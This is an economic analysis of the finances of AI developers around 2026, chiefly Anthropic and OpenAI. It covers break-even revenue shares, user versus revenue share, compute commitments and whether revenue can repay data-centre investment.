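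Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. One possible reason is that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, as Mowshowitz reports. Williams suggests another, that demand for Claude Code and similar products is getting close to its limit. If so, even a very good model would bring in less new spending than the last one did, and Anthropic would be in the third row of the 2026 example.

### Could a company become profitable by cutting training?

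The LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* argues that existing models already make money. If so, a company could in theory stop developing new ones and keep the profit. One price the post cites, $0.87 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, reflected a temporary 75% discount, as a commenter pointed out, but the general argument doesn't depend on that example.

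OpenAI would still have lost money in 2025 and early 2026 if it had cut research, because its other costs alone were higher than its revenue. Cutting research would have made Anthropic profitable at first. If the company's only computing costs in the third quarter had been for serving paying customers, its loss of $0.6 billion would have been a profit of about $6.8 billion, or 40% of revenue.

How long that profit would last depends on how fast customers would leave. The next table starts from Anthropic's third quarter and assumes that the company stops all other computing and that revenue holds for one quarter, then falls by a fixed percentage every quarter. It also assumes that the inference margin stays at 85% and that costs other than computing stay at $7.7 billion.

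| Fall in revenue per quarter | Operating profit, first quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 20% | $6.8 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.6 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| 40% | $6.8 billion | $1.0 billion | −$2.5 billion | −$4.5 billion |

Anthropic's older models lost about 15% of their revenue per quarter in 2026, a rate between those in the first two rows. Many of those customers moved to newer Claude models and might have stayed longer if Anthropic hadn't offered any. But the market was growing, and some of the customers who stayed would have left for a rival's new model. On OpenRouter, where switching takes almost no effort, a leading model loses half its revenue share in about twelve weeks, a faster decline than in the last row.

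The table is too pessimistic in one way, because the company could also cut staff and would pay the cloud companies less as its sales fell. But it is too optimistic in assuming that prices hold. If a rival had released a model like Opus 5.5 and Anthropic had nothing newer than Opus 5, Anthropic would have to cut its price by 40% to match the rival's cost per task. With an 85% margin, it earns 85 cents on a task that sells for a dollar. At 60 cents, it would earn 45 cents, so its profit per task would fall by almost half even if every customer stayed.

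Open-weight developers would add to this pressure. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* argues that if a company stops releasing better models, open-weight models will catch up and offer the same abilities for much less. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B, which matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Sonnet 4.5. Customers wouldn't all leave at once, because matching a model on selected benchmarks is easier than replacing it in a company's daily work. But a company that had stopped training would have no better model to offer them as they left.

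If all the companies cut training together, none would lose customers to a better model, and each could keep more of its revenue. But any one of them could then gain by increasing training again, and the makers of open-weight models might never have cut back. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The prospectus also warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its own research, which suggests that it expects the race to speed up. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Fortune, 2026).

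High inference margins also encourage companies to spend more on training. *Revenue per megawatt* quotes an example from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, in which a company spends $10 on inference capacity and earns $50 from it, leaving $40 that it can put into training. A rival with the same margin that pays out the $40 as profit will probably have the weaker model a year later.

A smaller cut is more realistic than stopping altogether. If Anthropic had reduced its other computing by 25% in the third quarter, it would have saved about $1.8 billion and made an operating profit of $1.3 billion. Customers might not have noticed, depending on which experiments it dropped, and any effect on sales would have come months later. A company preparing for a stock-market listing could therefore report better results for a quarter or two by making such a cut, and outsiders would find it hard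 to distinguish from greater efficiency.

Anthropic's finances have improved without such cuts because its revenue grew faster than its spending on computing. Training costs don't rise with use, so a company that keeps adding customers can spend more on research than its rivals and still lose less money.

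## How returns depend on user share

The same research spending takes up a smaller share of revenue at a company with more revenue. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on research, and one has revenue of $20 billion while the other has $100 billion. Research takes half of the smaller company's revenue and a tenth of the larger one's. The larger company can use the difference to cut prices, spend more on its next model or make a profit.

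AI companies pay for research out of revenue, though news reports usually compare them by number of users. OpenAI has several times as many users as Anthropic but less revenue.

### The break-even revenue share

A company breaks even when its gross profit covers its fixed costs, meaning the costs that don't rise with sales. For an AI company, these are mainly training and research, plus some staff and offices. Its gross profit is its share of the market's revenue, multiplied by its gross margin, so

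break-even revenue share = fixed cost / (market revenue × gross margin)

Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI assistants and models, and each company has annual fixed costs of $40 billion and a gross margin of 60%. The break-even share is 40 / (200 × 0.6), or one third. Three companies with equal shares would therefore each break even, while four would each lose $10 billion a year.

| Gross margin | Gross profit in the whole market | Break-even revenue share | Equal companies that can survive |
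|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $170 billion | 24% | 4 |
| 60% | $120 billion | 33% | 3 |
| 40% | $80 billion | 50% | 2 |
| 30% | $60 billion | 67% | 1 |

The lower rows assume that customers still spend $200 billion, which is optimistic if margins fall because of a price war. If costs per token stay the same, a fall in margin from 60% to 40% means that prices fall by a third, so customers would have to buy 50% more tokens to keep the market at $200 billion. If they bought no more than before, the market would shrink to $133 billion and the break-even share would rise to 75%, so only one company could break even. The actual outcome is probably between these cases, because Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of just above one for a single seller, and total demand probably responds less to price.

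The same formula roughly shows how far the two largest independent companies were from breaking even in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had about $15.0 billion of costs other than serving paying customers. At an inference margin of 85%, it needed $17.6 billion of revenue to break even, and it had $17.0 billion. If OpenAI's gross margin was still 39%, as in the first quarter, its other costs (excluding pay in shares) were about $14.8 billion. It would have needed $38 billion of revenue to break even, and it had $10 billion. On these estimates, the two companies together needed about twice the revenue they had. Anthropic's break-even point is somewhat higher than this estimate because some of its other costs, such as the cloud companies' share of sales, rise with revenue.

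### Why a larger market may not hold more companies

In the formula, doubling the market halves the break-even share, so the market should support twice as many companies. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton's study of food and drink industries in six countries, explains why this often doesn't happen. A sunk cost is money that a company can't get back if it leaves the market. When technology fixes that cost, as it does for building the smallest efficient salt works, a larger market does support more companies. But where companies can win customers by spending more on advertising or research, they spend more as the market grows, and a few large companies continue to dominate.

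Suppose the AI market doubles to $400 billion while each company's fixed costs stay at $40 billion and gross margins at 60%. Six equal companies can now break even. One of them doubles its research budget to $80 billion, builds a much better model and wins half the market. It earns $120 billion of gross profit and makes $40 billion after the research budget, while the other five each lose $16 billion. They have to match the $80 billion or leave. If they match it, the break-even share returns to one third and only three companies survive. In the original $200 billion market, the same move would have lost money, because half the market would have brought in only $60 billion of gross profit.

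Korinek and Vipra (2024) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They cited an estimate that spending on computing for the best models had tripled every year. If costs grow that fast, the number of companies a market of a given size can support shrinks quickly, and the industry moves towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. But the market was growing too, and they couldn't tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

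Two years later, revenue seems to have kept up with spending on computing, which has grown three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic. Together, the two companies had $56 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much as in all of 2025. The break-even share has therefore probably not risen much, but keeping it from rising depends on revenue continuing to grow at a rate very few industries have ever sustained.

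### How many users each assistant has

An AI assistant's user share is the fraction of all AI assistant users who use it. Someone who uses two assistants counts towards both, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

The companies count users differently. OpenAI reports weekly ChatGPT users, more than 1.2 billion in December 2026, according to DoNews. Google reports monthly users of its Gemini app, more than 1 billion in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The weekly count is stricter, because a person who opens an assistant once a month counts in every monthly figure but in only about a quarter of the weekly ones. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* has figures for several other assistants. For Copilot, the table uses a total that Microsoft gave investors in October 2025.

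| Assistant | Users | Date | Who counted and what |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than 1.2 billion a week | December 2026 | OpenAI, weekly users |
| Gemini | More than 1 billion a month | October 2026 | Google, users of the Gemini app |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | May 2025 | Meta, including use inside its other apps |
| Claude | 245 million a month | May 2026 | Estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower |
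| Copilot | More than 150 million a month | October 2025 | Microsoft, for all its Copilot products, including those for coding and security |
| Grok | 117 million a month | March 2026 | SpaceX's prospectus |

OpenAI's count may include some people more than once if they have several accounts or devices. OpenAI's own study acknowledges this, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. The company gave the same figure of 1.2 billion in late September, so ChatGPT has grown by at most a few percent since then, unless OpenAI is rounding heavily.

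Sensor Tower uses one method for every app, which makes its figures easier to compare. In May 2026, it estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users and Gemini had 662 million. Google's own figure for Gemini at the time was 900 million. Anthropic doesn't publish a user count. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that Claude's mobile app alone had 157 million monthly users in August 2026, up from 9 million a year earlier.

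### From user share to revenue share

Users bring in very different amounts of money, so a company's revenue share can be far from its user share:

revenue share = user share × (revenue per user / market average revenue per user)

A company with half of all users but only half the average revenue per user has a quarter of the revenue. The next table applies the formula to OpenAI and Anthropic alone, using Sensor Tower's May figures and each company's second-quarter revenue. A person who uses both assistants counts as two users.

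| April–June 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 1.1 billion | 245 million |
| Share of the two companies' users | 82% | 18% |
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue per user per month | $2.03 | $15.73 |
| Compared with the average of $4.53 | 0.45 times | 3.5 times |
| Share of the two companies' revenue | 37% | 63% |
| Operating result | −$12.3 billion | +$1.0 billion |

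OpenAI, whose assistant had the most users, lost $12.3 billion in three months, while Anthropic, with less than a quarter as many users, made an operating profit. The figure for OpenAI's operating loss, from 张, includes pay in shares. Anthropic had a small operating loss in the following quarter, but OpenAI's adjusted loss also grew.

Accounting explains part of the difference in revenue. If OpenAI counted cloud sales in full, as Anthropic does, its revenue share would be about 45%. The 245 million also excludes many people who use Claude through other companies' products, so Anthropic's true revenue per user is lower.

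Most of the gap comes from the kind of work people do. According to 许, the top 5% of users at Anthropic's business customers spend an average of $1,500 a month, as much as 75 people paying $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Business users who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month.

Anthropic's revenue share therefore depends on programmers. Lorica warns that they may be unusual customers, because companies tend to build more software when it gets cheaper, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims. If so, Anthropic's revenue per user will fall as it expands into other kinds of office work. Lorica also notes that 5 to 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, and it may lose that revenue.

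### How users could become profit later

Investors might accept OpenAI's losses if a large audience today leads to profits later, as it did for Facebook and Google. Korinek and Vipra write that in digital platform markets, many companies often entered and lost money for years before one or a few won nearly all the users and raised their profits. They attribute this to economies of scale, user inertia, improvements from user data, and network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join.

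AI assistants have strong economies of scale but weak network effects. A Facebook user benefits when friends join, but a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when other people use it. A large user base therefore has to become valuable in some other way.

**Habit** is worth money only if the company earns money on the user. If a fixed share of users leaves every month, then

value of a user = monthly profit on that user / share who leave each month

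When 10% of users leave each month, the average user stays for ten months. The table uses the earlier example, in which a subscriber brings in $12 a month after computing costs and a free user costs 53 cents a month more than advertising brings in.

| | 3% leave each month | 10% leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | $400 | $120 |
| Free user who never pays | −$18 | −$5 |

A free user who never subscribes costs more the longer they stay. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI spends about $130 on free use for each subscriber it gains, and it recovers that cost if fewer than about 9% of subscribers cancel each month. OpenAI doesn't publish its cancellation rate, which probably affects its profits more than its total number of users does.

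**Stored memory and files** make it harder to switch assistants. An assistant that has stored details of someone's job, family and earlier projects gives better answers than a new one. Individuals probably lose little by switching, though, since memories are mostly text, and they can ask the old assistant for a summary and paste it into the new one.

Companies have more to lose from switching. If a firm has 500 engineers who each cost $100 an hour, and each needs an eight-hour day to switch coding tools, switching costs the firm $400,000. If it spends $200 a month per engineer and a rival is 30% cheaper, switching saves $360,000 a year, so the firm needs about 13 months to recover the cost. A lead on benchmarks lasts 6 to 12 months, so the rival's advantage could disappear before then. The firm might therefore stay with a somewhat more expensive tool, but probably not with one that costs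 twice as much.

Before Anthropic's listing, PitchBook estimated that Claude Code had 54% of the market for business coding tools. The switching costs of such tools help Anthropic more than OpenAI, since most ChatGPT users haven't connected it to anything that would be difficult to replace. PitchBook also sees a risk in Anthropic's reliance on coding tools, because its revenue would suffer if businesses stopped buying more of them or divided their spending among specialised ones.

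Data from users can improve a model, which attracts more users, who provide more data. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is real but that user data aren't the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that if each additional piece of data is worth much less than the one before, companies that are behind can benefit more from extra data than the leader.

Anthropic's record supports this view, since it built models that compete with OpenAI's while having far fewer users. Data on how agents repair software may be more useful for training than a billion short conversations, so the type of user could matter more than the number. But businesses often pay for a promise that the AI company won't use their data, so some of the most valuable customers contribute the least to training.

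Default placement gives an assistant users who didn't seek it out. Meta AI reached 1 billion monthly users 20 months after its launch because it was built into WhatsApp and Instagram. Gemini, which Google includes on Android phones, took about 41 months. ChatGPT, which had no default placement, took about 44 months to reach 1 billion weekly users.

Data from the United States suggest that Gemini's users open it deliberately rather than by accident. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. In June, ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts that Americans sent to seven assistants and Gemini received 30%, according to Comscore figures that Rijo reports. If both sources are right, the average ChatGPT user sends only about 25% more prompts than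 the average Gemini user.

Default placement gets people to try an assistant, but they won't keep using it if they prefer another one. Microsoft put Copilot into Windows and its office software, which hundreds of millions of people use at work, but all its Copilot products together had about 150 million monthly users in October 2025.

Advertising benefits from scale, because advertisers prefer large audiences and the cost of building an advertising system doesn't depend on the number of users. Google's search business had $63.35 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If 4 billion people use it, a figure chosen for illustration, that is about $5.30 per person per month. ChatGPT could cover the cost of its free users several times over if it earned that much from each of them, but in August its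 advertising revenue was about 9 cents per free user.

Competition could prevent ChatGPT from getting close to Google's figure. In its third-quarter results, Alphabet, Google's parent company, didn't mention any advertising in the Gemini app. If Google keeps the app free of ads, filling ChatGPT's free plan with ads would give people a reason to leave.

### Switching and using several assistants

The value of a large audience also depends on how easily users switch assistants. ChatGPT's share of the American prompts in Comscore's data fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and the other five assistants' combined share rose from 13% to 20%. Comscore didn't disclose the size of its panel or a margin of error, but the change is large and consistent with other measures. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT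 was losing share to Gemini while it still had more than a billion monthly users. OpenAI had hoped to reach 1 billion users early in the year but missed that goal as competition slowed its growth, according to *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

ChatGPT's share could have fallen this much even if few people left it. If the total number of prompts grew by 40% between January and June, ChatGPT received as many in June as in January, and its rivals received all the additional prompts. Its worldwide user count rose over the year, which fits that explanation better than a large loss of users. The distinction matters little for the formula, because a company whose share of a growing market falls has less revenue to spread its research costs over than its rivals do.

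Many people could also use several assistants at once, which economists call multi-homing. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied this among software developers. He recorded the daily token use of 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025 and looked at what happened when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All three models gained users within weeks, but from different sources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious fall in the use of models from OpenAI or DeepSeek. Use of competing models didn't clearly fall after either Gemini release, so new models seem to have brought new use to the marketplace. Fradkin also found that four popular apps, two for coding and two for chatting with fictional characters, each used a mix of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular in both coding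 apps, even though it cost more than Gemini 2.5 Pro ($3 compared with $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a well-known coding benchmark.

Fradkin concludes that models differ in ways that customers care about, so a company can charge more than its costs without always having the best model. These differences also give customers reasons to keep using several models, so no company can expect to win the whole market.

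The study has two weaknesses as evidence about consumers. It covers three months on a marketplace for developers, where changing models can take one line of code, and excludes people who use ChatGPT's own app. It also measures use by app rather than by person, so an app that uses five models might have users who each stick to one. Comscore's and Emarketer's figures don't show how many people use more than one assistant, because they count each assistant separately.

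Korinek and Vipra note that a flat subscription fee discourages people from signing up with several companies, since the second subscription costs as much as the first. A person who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude might pay for the one they use for work and ask questions in the other two for free. All three companies then count that person as a user, but two of them pay for the computing without getting any subscription revenue. User share is therefore a poor guide to future profit when many people use several assistants.

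Startups change models quickly, but large firms approve new ones more slowly, which protects their main supplier, more often Anthropic. In the SemiAnalysis discussion that 许 describes, analysts also argued that OpenAI would struggle to win customers who had prepaid Anthropic large sums. But such commitments cover only about two months of Anthropic's sales, so most of its revenue isn't protected by contract.

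### Companies with other profits

Google, Microsoft and Meta can afford to have a smaller share than the formula requires, because an assistant can protect their other businesses. For these companies,

break-even revenue share = (fixed cost − profit protected elsewhere) / (market revenue × gross margin)

In the first example, with a $200 billion market, $40 billion of fixed costs and a 60% margin, the results are:

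| Profit that the assistant protects elsewhere | Break-even revenue share |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| $10 billion a year | 25% |
| $20 billion a year | 17% |
| $40 billion a year | 0% |

At the third quarter's rate, 5% of Google's revenue from Search is about $12.7 billion a year. If Gemini protects that much revenue from ChatGPT, Google could lose billions of dollars a year on Gemini and still be better off.

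Alphabet can also afford the losses. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $127.6 billion and operating income of $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua. With an additional loss as large as OpenAI's, it would still have made almost $30 billion. Its shared AI research cost $7.7 billion, about 6% of its revenue. OpenAI's research cost $8.6 billion in the first quarter, about 150% of its revenue. The two figures don't cover exactly the same things, but they show that research is much easier to pay for when it also improves search, cloud services and office software.

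This puts pressure on prices. In the example, an independent company with a third of the market breaks even. If a rival cuts prices until everyone's margin is 40%, and customers still spend $200 billion, the independent company loses $13 billion a year. The rival loses just as much on its assistant, but it can cover the loss with profits from search or advertising. Low prices may be the cheapest way for it to protect its main business, even if it isn't trying to drive anyone out.

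Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models without hurting its main business, which is advertising on its social networks. Meta was also behind the leading developers, and Korinek and Vipra think it could matter in the market only by releasing its models for free. Other companies then had to compete with a capable free model.

Google hasn't used its wealth as aggressively in everything it sells. Gemini 4 Argon's list price for developers is the same as Claude Opus 5.5's, although Google offered large credits in the autumn. The company is more patient about making money from consumers. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, described its plan for AI in Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". But in October, Google limited free Gemini accounts to its weakest model, and it offers Argon only to paying subscribers.

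Google didn't explain the change, but the shortage of chips may be one reason. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating income was $11.1 billion. Free use of the assistant takes up chips that Google could have used to serve cloud customers at a profit. As long as chips are scarce, even a company that can afford to lose money on its assistant has a good reason not to. If chips become plentiful, companies will have less reason to avoid price cuts.

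### How many companies could survive

Market shares have been less stable than a simple economies-of-scale argument predicts. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, had 30%, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite. Google had 7%, and Anthropic's direct sales were included under "others". Less than three years later, Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in third place on a popular ranking 17 months after its founding. Companies with enough money could still catch up, despite the leaders' large early shares.

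SemiAnalysis' president, Doug O'Laughlin, expects the market to become more like the chip industry, where the second-placed company usually has a smaller share and worse margins, according to 许. O'Laughlin thinks OpenAI will survive but remain stuck in a price war. Under the break-even formula, the lower margins would raise the share it needs to cover its fixed costs. In the $200 billion market, a leader with an 85% margin needs only 24% of the market's revenue to cover $40 billion of fixed costs, while a company that competes on price and has a 40% margin needs half. The market would have room for both, but not for a third company with the same costs and a 40% margin.

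Others in the discussion were less pessimistic about OpenAI. They pointed to its strength in selling to businesses, its long-term contracts and customers' use of several models. Fradkin's findings partly support the last point, because they suggest that customers don't all move to whichever model is best.

Smaller companies can also survive by spending less on research than the leaders. A developer that follows a few months behind, with fixed costs of $2 billion and a margin of 30%, needs just over 3% of the same market to break even. Many such companies could exist beside two or three large ones. They would limit what the large companies can charge for older abilities, which would make it harder for the large companies to raise prices after rivals leave.

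Korinek and Vipra also warn that large technology companies that both supply AI companies and compete with them could restrict their rivals' access to computing or customers. OpenAI depends heavily on such suppliers. In the first quarter of 2026, 72% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft and other large cloud companies, according to 张. A cloud company can therefore profit from an assistant's popularity even if its own assistant has few users and the popular one loses money.

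## Whether revenue can repay the capital committed

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend about $1.6 trillion on computing, roughly twelve times their combined annualized revenue of $130 billion. Their suppliers, mainly cloud companies and data-centre developers, have to build most of that capacity first, and many are borrowing to do it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI reportedly told its shareholders that at the end of 2025 it had an estimated $665 billion in commitments to cloud companies, running to 2030. Most of that is not on its balance sheet. The commitments average $133 billion a year, more than three times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue.

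OpenAI also gives investors a target for its total spending on computing. The target was $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says 856bn*). The February target was lower than OpenAI's existing commitments, so either the target and the commitments count different things or OpenAI expected to get out of some contracts.

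Reports of Anthropic's commitments vary even more, partly because it keeps signing new contracts. In September, Reuters reported from a confidential draft of the prospectus that they came to at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners (KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries the article). Tully added up seven contracts in the October prospectus and found $630 billion. The $441 billion figure counts only the 70% of that total that Anthropic can't cancel. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks down a third total, $750 billion, into about $450 billion of cloud contracts, more than $160 billion of chip leases and up to $150 billion of deals that Anthropic was still negotiating. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is probably Tully's $630 billion plus the deals under negotiation.

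Anthropic's own total is larger than any of these. It was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It covers purchase commitments and leases, including ones signed after September, and nearly all of it is for computing. According to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), Anthropic also expects to buy $125 to $150 billion of computing from Google between 2028 and 2031. These purchases are not in the total and would take it past $1 trillion.

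The payments are spread very unevenly:

| Period | Anthropic's commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Half of the total falls due after 2030, so the years to watch are 2028 to 2030.

### How much they can cancel

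The September draft gives amounts and terms for each partner, and Sean has later figures for three of them:

| Partner | September draft | November filing | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion | No. If it spends less, it pays Google the difference |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | Only after a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
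| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | | Only after a default |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | | Mostly yes, with 90 days' notice |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | | Reuters doesn't say |

The first four commitments add up to $414 billion in the draft, which is the 80% that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The SpaceX contract commits Anthropic to much less than its full value, because Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice. At the original price of $1.25 billion a month, those 90 days would cost less than $4 billion. SpaceX can cancel on the same terms, so Anthropic can't rely on keeping the capacity.

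If the Broadcom leases are still about $161 billion, at least $437 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 49% of the latest total, would be hard to cancel. The real share is probably much higher, because much of the rest seems to be long leases. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in a filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for its $665 billion.

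Anthropic pays the cloud companies as they deliver capacity, so construction delays postpone its bills. Parekh reports that at least 47 large US data-centre projects have been delayed, withdrawn or blocked by opponents this year, and that the research firm Bernstein considers only about 35% of planned projects credible. Anthropic can also leave its $45 billion deal with the cloud company Nscale under a clause tied to a large site in West Virginia. Delays would hurt Anthropic if demand grew as planned but help it if demand fell short.

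### What the cloud companies are spending

The five largest spenders on AI infrastructure, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, are projected to put around $700 billion into capital spending in 2026, according to *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

Adding the $700 billion to the AI companies' commitments would count some of the same spending twice. When Google builds a data centre for $38 billion and Anthropic rents it, Google recovers its money through Anthropic's rent. The question is whether the people and businesses that use AI pay enough to cover the cost of the building once.

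### The yearly charge for capital

Investors who put $100 billion into data centres want the money back before the equipment wears out, plus what they could have earned elsewhere. If they want 10% a year and the equipment lasts three years, they need $40.2 billion a year:

| Year | Owed at the start | 10% return | Payment | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $40.2 billion | $69.8 billion |
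| 2 | $69.8 billion | $7.0 billion | $40.2 billion | $36.6 billion |
| 3 | $36.6 billion | $3.7 billion | $40.2 billion | 0 |

The general formula, with r for the yearly return and n for the number of years, is the one that banks use for mortgages:

yearly charge = amount invested × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Over five years, the charge on $100 billion falls to $26.4 billion. Revenue has to be higher than that, because it also has to pay for electricity, staff and sales. The share of revenue left after those running costs is the cash margin, so

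required revenue = yearly charge / cash margin

| Equipment lasts | Yearly charge | Revenue needed at a 30% cash margin | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 billion | $134 billion | $80 billion | $57 billion |
| 4 years | $32 billion | $105 billion | $63 billion | $45 billion |
| 5 years | $26 billion | $88 billion | $53 billion | $38 billion |
| 6 years | $23 billion | $77 billion | $46 billion | $33 billion |

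A margin of 50% is reasonable for a company like Anthropic. Its costs other than computing were about 45% of revenue in the third quarter, which left 55% for computing, including electricity.

### How long chips keep their value

In the table, shortening the assumed lifetime of a chip from five years to three raises the required revenue by half. That lifetime is one of the most disputed numbers in the industry. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over five or six years, when Nvidia released a better generation every year or two. Nvidia replied that its customers' choice of four to six years matched how long chips really stay in use, and that chips from 2020 were still heavily used. The technology companies also disagree with each other. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed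 life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

Chips usually become obsolete before they wear out, so the argument is about how much an old chip can earn. Epoch AI estimates that running a data centre for a year costs about 2% as much as building it, so owners will keep using old chips long after their resale value has fallen. That favours Nvidia's side of the argument. But if electricity is scarce, an owner can earn more by replacing old chips with new ones that do more work on the same power.

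Rental prices have held up so far. Blake reports that specialised providers charge $2.00 to $3.50 an hour for a chip, in a comparison based on the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. That is no lower than the $2 DeepSeek assumed in early 2025. An H100 bought at launch has therefore still been earning money in its fourth year, though this has been during a shortage.

A chip that lasts five years can be as expensive as one that lasts three if its rental price falls quickly. If the price falls by 30% a year, the rate at which Gundlach and colleagues assumed hardware gets cheaper, $100 billion of chips would have to earn $44.7 billion in the first year to return 10%. That is more than the three-year charge, because the chips would earn only $10.7 billion in the fifth year.

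Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. If the other 20% lasts twenty years, the charge on $100 billion falls from $26.4 billion to $23.5 billion with five-year chips, and from $40.2 billion to $34.5 billion with three-year chips.

### Estimates of the revenue the industry needs

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known early estimate of the revenue needed to repay AI investment in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He started with Nvidia's expected sales of data-centre chips, about $150 billion a year. He doubled this to cover buildings, power and other equipment, then doubled it again, to $600 billion, so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. He allowed for about $100 billion of actual AI revenue, most of it a generous guess, leaving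 a gap of $500 billion.

Cahn's calculation does not account for time. The $600 billion is the total revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their whole life, not each year. Under the formula above, the same $300 billion of data centres would need $158 billion of revenue a year for five years.

In its 2025 technology report, the consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $500 billion of capital spending a year by 2030. It assumed that cloud companies can sustainably invest about a quarter of their revenue, so that spending would require $2 trillion of annual revenue. Even if companies moved their own computing to the cloud and spent the savings from AI on more AI, Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short.

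JPMorgan's analysts, also in 2025, estimated that a 10% return on the AI investment they expected through 2030 would take $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, which they equated to about $35 a month from every iPhone user. This is a third of Bain's figure, mainly because Bain assumes that companies will keep investing $500 billion a year and must fund it from sales, while JPMorgan calculates the revenue that would give investors a fair return on a given sum.

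Capital spending in 2026 is already higher than Bain's figure for 2030. Putting this year's $700 billion into the formula, at a 50% cash margin, gives:

| | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge on 2026 spending | $185 billion | $281 billion |
| Revenue needed each year | $369 billion | $563 billion |

This covers one year of building. If the companies kept spending $700 billion a year, after five years they would be paying for five sets of chips at once, each with a five-year life, and would need about $1.8 trillion a year in revenue, close to Bain's estimate.

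Williams's figure for Anthropic alone, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, can be checked in a similar way. Anthropic's commitments are rent payments, so they already include a return for the owners of the computing capacity. In the third quarter, computing took 58% of Anthropic's revenue and the company roughly broke even. If computing costs $117 billion a year in 2028 to 2030 and takes the same share, revenue has to average about $200 billion a year. At the second quarter's share of 48%, which left an operating margin of 8%, revenue has to average $244 billion.

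### Actual revenue, counted once

Adding up the AI revenue that companies report counts some money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $58 for computing, the two companies report $158 of revenue between them, but the customer paid only $100. Any return on the data centre has to come out of that $100.

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count what customers pay for the models and ignore what the AI companies pay their suppliers. Counting cloud sales in full, as Anthropic does, Anthropic's annualized revenue in the autumn was about $80 billion and OpenAI's about $70 billion, for a total of $150 billion. At a 50% cash margin, that leaves $75 billion a year for capital. This could repay $284 billion of data centres over five years, or $187 billion over three, compared with the $700 billion the industry is spending this year.

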